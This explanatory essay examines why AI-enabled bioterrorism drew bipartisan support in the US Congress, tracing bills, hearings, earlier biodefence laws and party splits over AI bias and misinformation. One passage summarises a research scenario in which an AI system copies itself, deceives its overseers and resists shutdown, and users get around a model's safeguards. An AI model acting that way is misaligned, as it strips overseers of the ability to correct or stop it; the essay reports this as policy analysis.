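# Why AI-Enabled Bioterrorism Drew Support from Both US Parties

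## What the bioterrorism framing claims and how to measure agreement on it

Bioterrorism is the deliberate use of a disease-causing organism or a toxin to kill or sicken people. Since 2023, both Republican and Democratic politicians in the US have warned that artificial intelligence could help more people carry out such an attack. They are mostly concerned about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The parties have tended to disagree about some other effects of AI, especially bias in automated decisions and the spread of misinformation.

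The contrast appears within one Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025. In July 2023 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, and Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, introduced two bills on AI and biological and chemical threats. Both would have directed the federal health official in charge of emergency preparedness to study the danger. Markey said in the announcement that health security "isn't a Democrat or Republican issue" (Office of Senator Edward Markey, *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI*, 2023). Anna Eshoo, a Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Republican, led a House version of one of the bills, according to the law firm Akin (*Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, 2023).

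Fourteen months later, Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which would make companies test algorithms before and after using them in important decisions about people's lives. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, named one co-sponsor, the Democrat Mazie Hirono. When Markey reintroduced the bill in December 2025, the official record of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) listed five senators, all Democrats. More than twenty House members joined them, and the list in Office of Representative Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), contains no Republicans.

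Members of both parties tried to write a rule on biased algorithms together, as part of a broad privacy bill called the American Privacy Rights Act. In June 2024 the drafters cut the section on AI, algorithms and civil rights, as Axios reported in *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). Days later the committee's leaders cancelled the session to vote on the bill. Akin's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024) attributed the cancellation to Republican opposition to a different provision, the right of individuals to sue.

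Differences in what Markey's bills require weaken the comparison between them. The AI Civil Rights Act would place binding duties on companies, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) would have required a government office to assess the risk and allowed it to follow up with monitoring and research. Legislators usually find it easier to agree on a study than on a rule, whatever the subject, so some of the gap between the two records may reflect how little the bioweapons bills demanded.

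### The argument, step by step

Framing an issue means choosing which aspect of it to present to an audience. The bioterrorism framing presents the danger of advanced AI mainly as the help it could give to terrorists, criminals or hostile states seeking biological weapons and, by extension, chemical or nuclear ones. Officials often group these with radiological weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

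The argument is that few people know enough biology to make a weapon, and a capable model could supply some of the missing knowledge. Specialists call this "uplift", which *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains as an increase in a person's knowledge or skills in the biological sciences. More people could then attempt an attack, and Markey and Budd's announcement warned of dangerous weapons in the hands of people with "limited technical knowledge". Because some diseases spread from person to person, a single success could be enough for a catastrophe, and the Markey–Budd bill refers to "sudden, extraordinary loss of life".

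Expected deaths from bioterrorism equal the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the deaths per success. The argument is that AI raises both the number of attempts and their chance of success, and that even a small increase in either would matter a great deal because the deaths per success could already be very large.

Critics can question the argument's feasibility and timing. The Congressional Research Service notes that a biological design from an AI model has no practical use until someone physically makes and tests it, and that many such designs may not work. The timing is also uncertain. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 that AI systems could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. But a politician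 can use the argument without a forecast, as long as the harm is plausible and easy to picture and someone is to blame for it.

Misuse involves a human attacker, which separates it from loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Wasil and colleagues treat the two as different emergencies. In their biological scenario, users get around the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop a weapon. In their loss-of-control scenario, which has no attacker, a company uses its AI system to speed up its own research, and the system becomes able to copy itself, deceive its overseers and resist shutdown. Their story also includes national security officials who know of this possibility but rank it below misuse and competition with China.

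Others draw the same line. The Federation of American Scientists' briefing for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, suggests asking anyone with a proposal whether they are worried about accidents, adversarial misuse or losing control over autonomous systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI and Anthropic published frameworks in mid-2026 that list biological dangers and loss of control as separate categories. The distinction affects the remedy, because checking customers who order DNA may stop a terrorist but would do much less about a company that has lost control of its own system. The Markey–Budd bill blurs the line somewhat. It covers AI that people use "intentionally or unintentionally" to develop pathogens, which is wider than the framing its sponsors used to promote it.

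### Shared goals, disputed means

Donald Stokes's *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963) gave political scientists terms for issues on which the parties seem to agree. It criticized the economist Anthony Downs's 1957 model, in which parties and voters occupy places on a line from left to right and each voter picks the nearest party. Stokes objected that on many issues nearly all voters stand at the same place. He called these valence issues, and he called issues on which voters want opposite things position issues.

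A strong economy is the usual example of a valence issue, and Magyar, Wagner and Zur (2023) use it in *Party strategies*. All parties favor a strong economy, so they compete over who can be trusted to deliver one. How to strengthen it is a position issue, since some voters want higher taxes and more generous benefits and others want the reverse. One subject can therefore contain both kinds of issue, and people who agree on a goal may disagree about how to reach it.

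AI-enabled bioterrorism fits this pattern closely. Preventing a biological attack is a valence issue because no party or group of voters in the United States favours one. Politicians can still disagree about how to prevent an attack, including whether to require a licence to build the largest models, as a bipartisan group of senators around Mitt Romney suggested in 2024, and whether to make DNA sellers screen their orders. They can also disagree about preemption, the use of a federal rule to override state laws on the same subject. A speech against bioterrorism does not show a politician's view on any of these policies.

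A second idea, issue ownership, concerns which party benefits when voters think about a shared goal. John Petrocik's *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (1996) proposes that candidates stress the problems their party is known for handling well, and that voters then judge by whichever problems are on their minds. Petrocik tested the theory on the presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, using news reports, voters' own lists of important problems and their votes. He found that candidates emphasised different problems and that election results followed voters' concerns.

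Taxes are a clear case. Patrick Egan's *Partisan Priorities* shows that in surveys from 1981 to 2012 the public consistently trusted Republicans more on taxes and Democrats more on health care. Egan attributes these reputations to what each party prioritizes when it governs, rather than to voters preferring the owning party's policies or to that party getting better results. He also reports mixed evidence on whether campaigns keep to their own issues, so the theory is better at explaining their incentives than at predicting their behaviour.

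Warner's recent *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions* reports that US voters put Republicans ahead on crime and defence and Democrats ahead on health care. A biological attack falls into both areas because it is an act of terrorism and also an epidemic. This may help explain why a Democrat and a Republican on the Senate's health committee could each take it up without adopting the other party's issue. This is an inference from the theory, as Petrocik and Egan were not writing about AI, and an issue that neither party owns today could become associated with one of them.

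### Five grades of support

The goal is easy to endorse, so support is stronger evidence of agreement when supporters have to give something up. The table lists five grades of support, from the least sacrifice to the most.

| Grade | What counts as evidence | Why it is harder to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Speeches, letters and press releases from members of both parties | Almost no cost |
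| Co-sponsored bills | A bill with sponsors from both parties | Sponsors must commit to particular wording |
| Floor votes | A recorded vote in a full chamber, with many members of each party in favour | Leaders must give up scarce time, and every member must choose |
| Enacted law | A text that both chambers pass and the president signs | Two chambers and the president must accept the same words |
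| Funded and enforced programmes | Money, staff, rules in force and penalties, preferably under presidents of both parties | Congress must keep paying and officials must keep acting |

Co-sponsoring a bill is a real but small commitment. Congress Docket lists 19 July 2023 as the date of both the introduction of the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* and the last action on it. The Senate sent the bill to committee that day, and it went no further. Most bills end the same way, so its failure to advance is weak evidence that anybody opposed it.

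The main obstacle to a Senate vote is the filibuster, the practice of delaying a bill to prevent a decision on it. Senators may debate for as long as they wish unless the Senate ends debate through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators must file a motion, and 60 of the 100 must normally vote for it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains. Even then, the Senate may spend up to 30 more hours on the bill. A threat of delay is often enough to keep the majority leader from scheduling a bill. In October 2025 Republicans held 53 seats, and Bloomberg's *What's the 'Nuclear Option' to Kill the Filibuster?* (2025) described almost all bills as doomed without 60 votes.

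On ordinary legislation, a party with fewer than 60 senators needs votes from the other side, which is why cross-party support matters so much. Parties can get these votes. In one count during the 2021–22 Congress, Pew Research Center found that 13 of the 29 pieces of legislation that had faced a cloture vote had become law.

Roll Call reported in *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) that President Trump wants Senate Republicans to abolish the filibuster for legislation. Independent Voter News reported in *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) that in December 2026 Democrats were weighing five ways to change it, although they disagreed and Trump could still veto whatever they passed.

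Members of Congress who cannot get time for their own bill often try to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so it is a dependable way to enact smaller provisions, including those on AI. But this makes agreement on those provisions harder to measure, because a senator who votes for the whole defence bill may have no opinion on an AI clause in it. Only a separate vote on that clause would show one.

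Presidents can also act without a vote in Congress. An executive order has the force of law if the Constitution or a statute authorizes it, but a later president can generally revoke it with another order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a rule about notices to workers on their right not to join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009. Donald Trump could likewise revoke Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025.

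A president also cannot spend more than Congress has appropriated, and an executive order does not guarantee results. In his first week, Obama ordered steps towards closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, but it was still open in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. An executive order on AI and biological weapons therefore shows what one administration wanted. There is better evidence that the parties agree when a president of the other party keeps, funds and enforces the policy.

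State legislatures matter because Congress has left them room to regulate AI. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of November 2026, Congress had enacted no law giving federal agencies broad authority over AI. States can write their own rules until a federal law overrides them, and some in Washington have pressed for such a law. Government Executive noted in *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025) that a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation was again under discussion when Markey reintroduced his civil rights bill. State legislators also cast recorded votes on AI bills that never reach the floor in Congress, so their records are a useful check on what members of Congress say.

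## Terrorists as an enemy both parties accept

Nobody in Congress represents terrorists, so a politician can warn about them without accusing a voter, a donor or an ally. An infectious disease can spread to any town, so everyone is a potential victim. Warning about biased hiring software is riskier, because the politician is accusing American employers of treating some Americans worse than others. Listeners may disagree about whether that is true and who should pay to fix it.

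The usual remedies also place little burden on most people. A rule for the largest AI models would bind a few companies, and most voters would never notice it. This makes the rule easy to support in public, but the companies have a strong reason to lobby against it because they would bear almost the whole cost. Voters would each gain only a little safety, so they have less reason to follow the bill through committee. Framing the issue around terrorists is therefore more likely to attract speeches and co-sponsors than to produce binding rules.

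The attacker does not have to be a foreigner for both parties to see him as an enemy. The first federal controls on dangerous pathogens followed the actions of an American whom neither party would defend.

### Biodefence laws before AI

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by post from a laboratory supplier. Few rules restricted such purchases. The next year a Republican Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, and Bill Clinton, a Democrat, signed it. One section required the health department to list the organisms and toxins most dangerous to the public, which officials call select agents, and to regulate their transfer between laboratories.

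The 1996 rules covered shipping but not possession. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, told the House that a laboratory that had acquired anthrax before 1997 did not have to register unless it sent the material to another laboratory (Congressional Record, 2002). He warned that a rogue employee or a terrorist group could easily obtain the anthrax.

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, and five people died. The Congressional Research Service described the attacks as small compared with the scenarios specialists had imagined, but large enough to strain the public health system. Congress responded with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to hold a select agent without a peaceful purpose and barred certain people from having one at all. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response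 Act, which George W. Bush signed on 12 June 2002, required everyone who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent to register with the government. It also introduced background checks for laboratory staff, criminal penalties for unregistered possession, and parallel Agriculture Department rules for agents that threaten crops and livestock.

These laws control access to a dangerous material by vetting the people who handle it. Senators later proposed similar controls on computing power and AI models.

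In 2004 Congress also passed the Project BioShield Act, which the Bush administration had proposed in early 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. Companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that might never appear, so the government promised to buy the treatments and planned to spend $5.6 billion over ten years. Bush signed the act on 21 July, according to the National Institutes of Health's legislative record.

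Both acts passed almost unanimously. The Congressional Record (2002) for 23 May gives the Senate's vote on the first act, and the Congressional Record (2004) gives the House's vote on the second. Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00099* gives the Senate's vote on the second. The party figures below come from ProPublica's *House Vote 189*, *House Vote 376* and *Senate Vote 99*, except those for the Senate in 2002, which are worked out from the party balance and the two absences. Independents account for the small differences between the party figures and the totals.

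| Final vote | Total | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism Act, House, 22 May 2002 | 425–1 | 215–1 | 208–0 |
| Bioterrorism Act, Senate, 23 May 2002 | 98–0 | 48–0 | 49–0 |
| Project BioShield Act, Senate, 19 May 2004 | 99–0 | 51–0 | 47–0 |
| Project BioShield Act, House, 14 July 2004 | 414–2 | 221–2 | 192–0 |

Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, cast the only vote against the 2002 act, and Jeff Flake of Arizona joined him in voting against BioShield. Several members who voted yes later worked on the issue of AI and biological weapons. Markey, Eshoo and the Kansas Republican Jerry Moran supported both acts in the House, and Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, supported both in the Senate.

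Fear of terrorism alone did not produce such margins. The House had passed the PATRIOT Act, which widened government surveillance, by 357 votes to 66. Just before the bioterrorism vote in May 2002, 32 members voted against the terms of debate for a customs security bill. One critic of that bill said it would give customs agents "an incentive to violate our privacy and our civil liberties". Both measures gave officials more power over ordinary people, while the Bioterrorism Act mainly placed duties on laboratories, water systems and food businesses. The comparison is rough, because the measures differed in many other ways.

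Members could vote the same way without agreeing on who the enemy was, as Billy Tauzin and Schiff did. Tauzin, the Louisiana Republican who managed the bill in the House, presented it as a bipartisan response to "the enemies of our country" in a week when, he admitted, the parties had been quarrelling over the September 11 attacks. In the same debate Schiff argued that the anthrax had very probably come from an American laboratory. The FBI later agreed, concluding in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters. Ivins died before prosecutors charged him, and a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the source.

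### What COVID-19 changed

In 2002 members of both parties treated defence against a biological attack and against an ordinary epidemic as nearly the same task. Christopher Shays, a Connecticut Republican, told the House that preparing for a terrorist smallpox attack would also help with a natural influenza pandemic. The act's full title put public health before bioterrorism, and it funded hospitals, local health departments and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

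COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans, made that pairing much harder to sustain. The pandemic also threatened everyone, but the measures against it, including closed schools, masks and vaccination, affected everyone too. The people who objected to them were voters, and they blamed officials from one party or the other. Republicans became much less likely than Democrats to be vaccinated, even though the Trump administration had paid to develop the vaccines.

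Congress fought most sharply over mandates. In November 2021 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring workers at large employers to get vaccinated or take weekly tests. The Senate voted 52 to 48 the next month to overturn it, with all 50 Republicans and two Democrats in favour. The House did not take up the measure, but the Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022.

The parties also fought over where the virus came from. Republicans argued that it had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, and pointed to US grants that had supported coronavirus research there. Many Democrats at first saw this as an attack on scientists or an excuse for Trump's handling of the pandemic. But in March 2023 both parties backed a narrow bill requiring the government to declassify intelligence on possible links between the Wuhan laboratory and the virus. It passed the Senate without objection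 and the House by 419 votes to none. Members could support it whatever they believed about the virus's origin, and the institution under suspicion was foreign.

The argument over the virus's origin gave Republicans a reason to care about biosecurity that did not depend on public health officials. It drew attention to gain-of-function research, a loose term for experiments that give an organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Scientists do this work to learn which viruses might cause a pandemic, though critics fear that the altered viruses could start an outbreak themselves. The Obama administration paused federal funding for some of this research in 2014, and the first Trump administration lifted the pause in 2017, so the issue was not clearly partisan before 2020.

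After 2020 the issue acquired a domestic enemy, at least for a time. Rand Paul, a Kentucky senator whose father had cast the only vote against the 2002 act, accused Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease official, of funding dangerous virus research in Wuhan. Fauci denied it. In 2024 Paul introduced the Risky Research Review Act, which would let an independent board block federal grants for dangerous experiments. President Trump restricted such research by executive order in May 2025.

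A Republican could now favour strict controls on biology while distrusting the health agencies, or even because of that distrust. In 2002, by contrast, members of Congress praised the same agencies and voted them more money. The newer reasoning also adds American scientists and officials to the list of suspects, so it is a less comfortable basis for agreement with Democrats than a warning about terrorists.

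Neither party turned against BioShield, which had been designed from the start to counter weapons, but its renewal could still stall when tied to health legislation. Congress had come to renew the programme through a wider law on pandemics and other emergencies, and parts of that law lapsed in September 2023. The dispute was about more than COVID-19, since House Democrats had objected that the Republican renewal bill did nothing about drug shortages. The Alliance for Biosecurity (2024), an industry group, marked the twentieth anniversary of the Senate's BioShield vote by asking Congress to reauthorize the programme's special fund. Meanwhile, Congress went on appropriating money for BioShield purchases.

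### The first AI proposals

Markey and Budd introduced their two bills in July 2023, two months after the government ended the COVID-19 emergency. Markey, who sat on the Senate's health committee, said that health security was not a partisan issue and added, "It is an issue of national security," Burgan reported for MeriTalk. Budd talked of "AI-generated threats like biological or chemical weapons" and did not mention pandemics in his statement.

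The bills still depended on the health department. The first would have required it to assess the risks, and the second would have required it to write a strategy for responding to AI-related biological and chemical threats and send it to Congress within 180 days. The U.S. Senate text of the assessment bill covered open-source models, which anyone can download, but only as a subject for study. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

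On 25 July 2023, a week after the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, led the panel, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Amodei told them that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to find out how much its models might help an attacker.

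Amodei's case rested on uplift, meaning AI's ability to supply knowledge that people cannot find through a search engine or in textbooks. AI tools of the day could supply some of this knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. He forecast that they might supply all of it within two or three years if they kept improving at the same rate. He asked Congress to protect the supply chain for AI chips and models, require testing of new models before release, and fund research on how to measure their dangers.

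This went beyond what Markey and Budd had proposed. A company chief was telling senators that products like his own might become part of the weapon and that the government should test them. His position made the warning more credible, but he also had an interest in the outcome. Large companies can more easily afford tests and lawyers, so a testing rule might protect them from smaller competitors.

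The other two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also discussed the danger that people might lose control of very capable systems. Senators could have built a bill around either concern, but the later proposals from Romney's group addressed only the misuse of AI by people.

Two more hearings that September helped shape them. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Romney, a Utah Republican, led a subcommittee that heard from witnesses including Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The witnesses said that advanced models could aid extreme threats and that the government might lack the legal powers to respond. At the Senate's energy committee, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory predicted that a small group working in secret with powerful AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. Romney, Reed, Moran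 and Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats, cited both hearings when they published their own plan.

### The Romney framework

The four senators set out the plan in a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, dated 16 April 2024 and released by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024). They named "terrorists or adversarial nation state regimes" as the potential culprits. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the announcement from Reed's office, added "less sophisticated bad actors". All of these are criminals or foreign governments. The plan would impose duties on the companies without blaming them, and the senators praised the private sector as "the engine that makes our economy the envy of the world".

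The framework covered four kinds of weapon: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear. The letter emphasized biology, citing work by RAND, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and researchers connected with MIT and Harvard. The senators conceded that a determined person could already find much of the information online, but they worried about a single tool that would assemble it for an untrained person asking simple questions. They also cited a test in which a chatbot gave instructions for a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, although the framework did not cover radiological weapons.

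The rules would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. The 10^26 threshold came from Biden's executive order of October 2023, but the senators did not adopt the order's much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A specialized biology model could therefore have escaped the rules even if it was more useful to a weapon designer than a large chatbot. Reed's office described the covered models as "still yet to be developed", so the rules would not have applied to any product then on sale.

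Those rules would have applied at three stages:

- Companies selling or renting large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones.
- Developers would notify the government before training a covered model, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and protect the model from theft.
- Before release, developers would need a licence. The government could allow open release of a low-risk model and limit a riskier one to approved customers.

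The licensing review would consider only the four dangers, so an official who thought a model was unfair to job applicants could not have refused it a licence for that reason.

The senators suggested that oversight could go to a new interagency committee modelled on the one that reviews foreign investments for security risks, to the Commerce Department, to the Energy Department, or to a new agency. Whichever Congress chose would need specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security as well as AI scientists.

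In the first paragraph of their letter, the senators listed disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and the future of work, and said that solutions to them would be important. Their framework did not cover these subjects, and they presented it as an addition to proposals that did. This let Reed, who mentioned "ethical issues" in his own statement, sign the same document as two Republicans without anyone having to settle those questions. The framework also left out control of the AI systems themselves, which the nonprofit MIRI (2024) asked the senators to add.

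The framework matches almost every point of the account of a shared enemy, but its licence requirement went much further than a study. According to Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the group, now with Hassan, turned the framework into a bill in December 2024. They chose the Commerce Department to house a new review office, added radiological weapons to the list, and proposed penalties for companies that disobeyed. They also weakened the licence requirement by giving the office 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a presumption that it would approve the release.

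The senators called the bill the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a title that emphasized competition with foreign rivals over safety. It lapsed a few weeks later when that Congress ended, and Romney retired at the same time. Its sponsors had introduced it too late for hearings or a vote, so its failure is weak evidence of how many senators would have supported it.

### How much agreement cost

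A simpler explanation is that the parties agreed because neither had to give anything up. This fits the Markey–Budd bills, which would have required nothing of companies or voters, but it poorly describes what Congress did after 2001.

The 2002 act was expensive. Government Executive's *Senate OKs stripped-down version of bioterrorism bill* (2002) put the new funding at more than $4 billion, and Tauzin said $4.6 billion. The Republican Study Committee's *Legislative Bulletin* (2002), written for conservative House members, counted at least $2.364 billion in explicit sums and warned that open-ended provisions would probably add billions more. Shays told the House that the bill was costly and that more money would be needed. These figures are authorizations, which permit spending without providing it, but John Baldacci, a Maine Democrat, noted that Congress had already appropriated and distributed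 more than $1 billion for that year.

The act also imposed duties on laboratories, which faced criminal penalties for violations, on water systems serving more than 3,300 people, which had to prepare emergency plans, and on many food businesses, which had to register with the Food and Drug Administration. Negotiators made the duties on water systems and food businesses lighter than some members of Congress wanted. The Environmental Protection Agency would receive the water systems' assessments of their weak points, but it gained no power to define an acceptable assessment. Farms and restaurants did not have to register, and food inspectors could not demand recipes or financial records.

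The near-unanimous vote came after members had dropped some of the hardest questions from the bill during negotiations. Government Executive reported that senators regretted provisions missing from the final text. In the House, Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, voted yes but listed several unfinished matters, including the use of antibiotics on healthy farm animals, labels showing where food comes from, and the testing of medicines on children.

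Politicians disagreed over who should control BioShield's money. The administration wanted a permanent, unlimited appropriation. John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, welcomed Congress's decision to authorize funding instead, because biodefence would then have to compete with other national needs. Drug companies had good reason to support the programme. According to CIDRAP's *Senate passes 'Bioshield' bill*, Senator Edward Kennedy said a company with a successful product would "find a willing buyer in the federal government".

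The Romney group offered AI companies no such reward. Under its bill, a developer would pay for tests and security, wait for a government review, and face penalties for breaking the rules. Who had to pay may explain why biodefence spending became law and the AI bill did not. Taxpayers bore most of the expense of the earlier laws, which both parties accepted, while the AI bill would have imposed costs on an organized industry.

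Timing is the other difference, and it is hard to separate from cost. Congress first regulated select agents after Harris ordered the plague bacteria, and tightened the rules after anthrax reached its offices. Romney and his colleagues had expert warnings about AI but no attack to cite.

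## How bias, misinformation and job losses came to divide the parties

Some of the problems that the Romney group left out of its framework were already harming people. Employers and lenders were using software to sort applicants, and people were spreading fake sexual images of real women. This evidence did little to unite the parties because those suspected of causing the harm were American employers, technology companies and officials, and the parties had been arguing about all of them since long before ChatGPT.

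### Bias and civil rights

Software can discriminate without anyone intending it. If a company has mostly hired men, a program that learns from its past choices may score women lower. Under the American legal theory of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can count as discrimination if it harms one race or sex much more than another and the employer cannot justify it. The Supreme Court accepted the theory in 1971, in a case about a power company whose tests and diploma requirement kept Black workers out of better jobs. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. The theory matters especially for software, because a program has no intent for a plaintiff to prove.

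Conservatives have long objected that disparate-impact theory infers discrimination from statistics and pushes employers towards hiring by quota. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on it as far as the law allowed.

Democrats wanted the government to check AI for unequal results before it did damage. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, welcomed the training against algorithmic discrimination in Biden's October 2023 order (*Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI*, 2023). The office of Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, listed fighting "AI-enabled discrimination" among the priorities he had shared with the White House. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to safeguards for the government's own AI in areas such as benefits, and to a rule on discrimination by AI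 in health programmes. The administration also told agencies to stop using AI tools unless they could show that the tools were not harming the public, according to Fortune (2025).

Ted Cruz of Texas, then the Commerce Committee's senior Republican, had objected before Biden signed anything. In a statement for a September 2023 hearing, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he granted that misinformation, discrimination and security "certainly present challenges" but doubted that they were "worthy of new regulation". He argued that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already prohibited discrimination and that the government should enforce it as written. At this stage the disagreement was about means, since Cruz did not dispute that discrimination was wrong.

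Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, blames Biden's order for the split. In the group's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he said the order "quickly politicized this issue" and halted the growing cross-party momentum for legislation. Cruz's statement shows that the objections came before the order, although Biden's decision to act without Congress may well have hardened them.

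The parties' positions had certainly hardened by July 2024, when Republicans promised in their party platform to repeal Biden's order on AI. They accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI and said they would support development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", as Fortune (2024) reported. The order also contained rules on biological risk, including the computing threshold that the Romney group had borrowed, and the platform made no exception for them.

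That month the Commerce Committee took up the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill from Cantwell and the Indiana Republican Todd Young to establish the AI Safety Institute in law. Axios (2024) reported that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments. One, which had no co-sponsors, would have replaced the whole bill and halted rules based on the Biden order for ten years. MeriTalk reported that several of Cruz's attempts to weaken the order failed. But according to the newsletter Transformer, the committee adopted an amendment against guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should carry out "disparate impact or equity assessments". It then approved the amended bill by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). A voice vote does not record individual positions, so the Democrats may have disliked the amendment but accepted it to save the institute.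 The bill never became law.

When he returned to office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order and signed a replacement calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In July he signed another order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). That day he told an AI summit that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

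The July order identifies diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the ideology to keep out of AI. It defines DEI broadly, to include distorting facts about race or sex, discriminating on either ground, and using concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. This matches what Google's Gemini did in February 2024, before Google suspended the feature. Another example is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races.

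The order is milder than the speech. It applies only to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that federal agencies buy. Agencies must choose models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and avoid favouring "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. If it breaks the contract and does not fix the problem, it pays the cost of removing the model. The order also allows for exceptions for national security systems and advises the government to be hesitant about regulating AI models in the private market.

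The two parties now use "bias" to mean nearly opposite things. For the civil rights groups, a hiring program is biased if it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and a developer who adjusts it is correcting a fault. For supporters of the July order, an adjustment made to equalize results between groups may itself be the bias. Tech Policy Press, in a 2026 critique of the administration's approach, described this as recasting bias reduction as ideological interference. Both sides can still sincerely say they oppose discrimination, so they share some goal, but they disagree about what would count as reaching it. That makes bias a position issue, unlike a biological attack.

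### Misinformation and censorship

The dispute over misinformation was more recent but just as bitter. After Russian operatives used social media to interfere in the 2016 election, Democrats pressed the platforms to take down false claims, and the Biden administration later did the same with false claims about vaccines. Republicans objected when Twitter blocked links to a newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop weeks before the 2020 election, and when the largest platforms suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021. Missouri and Louisiana, both under Republican leaders, sued the federal government over its contacts with the platforms. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the states had no standing to sue, which left the underlying dispute unsettled.

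Democrats who warned about AI-generated falsehoods were thinking mainly of elections and public health, but many Republicans saw these warnings as a plan to let officials decide what a chatbot may say. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). Cruz wrote to the head of the Federal Trade Commission in 2023 to ask about any plans to regulate the constitutionally protected speech that companies use to train their models.

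A rule against misinformation requires someone to decide what is false, a judgment nobody has to make about a plan to spread anthrax. A false claim about a candidate usually helps one side, and that side will often deny that the claim is false.

The quarrel also reached the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that tests models for weapons risks. NIST houses CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute. At the July 2024 session Cruz complained that NIST had listed misinformation, environmental impacts and "systemic biases" among the risks of generative AI, MeriTalk reported. He went on to call the AI Safety Institute "radical". His dislike of NIST's views on bias thus gave him a reason to distrust the rest of its work.

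After the change of administration, the White House tried to remove the source of the complaint. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it told NIST to strike references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the agency's main guide to managing AI risks. That guide, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary, so the edits would change the advice companies can cite but not what they must do. The framework also lists fairness, with "harmful biases managed", among the features of trustworthy AI. The instruction does not mention that passage, so it might survive.

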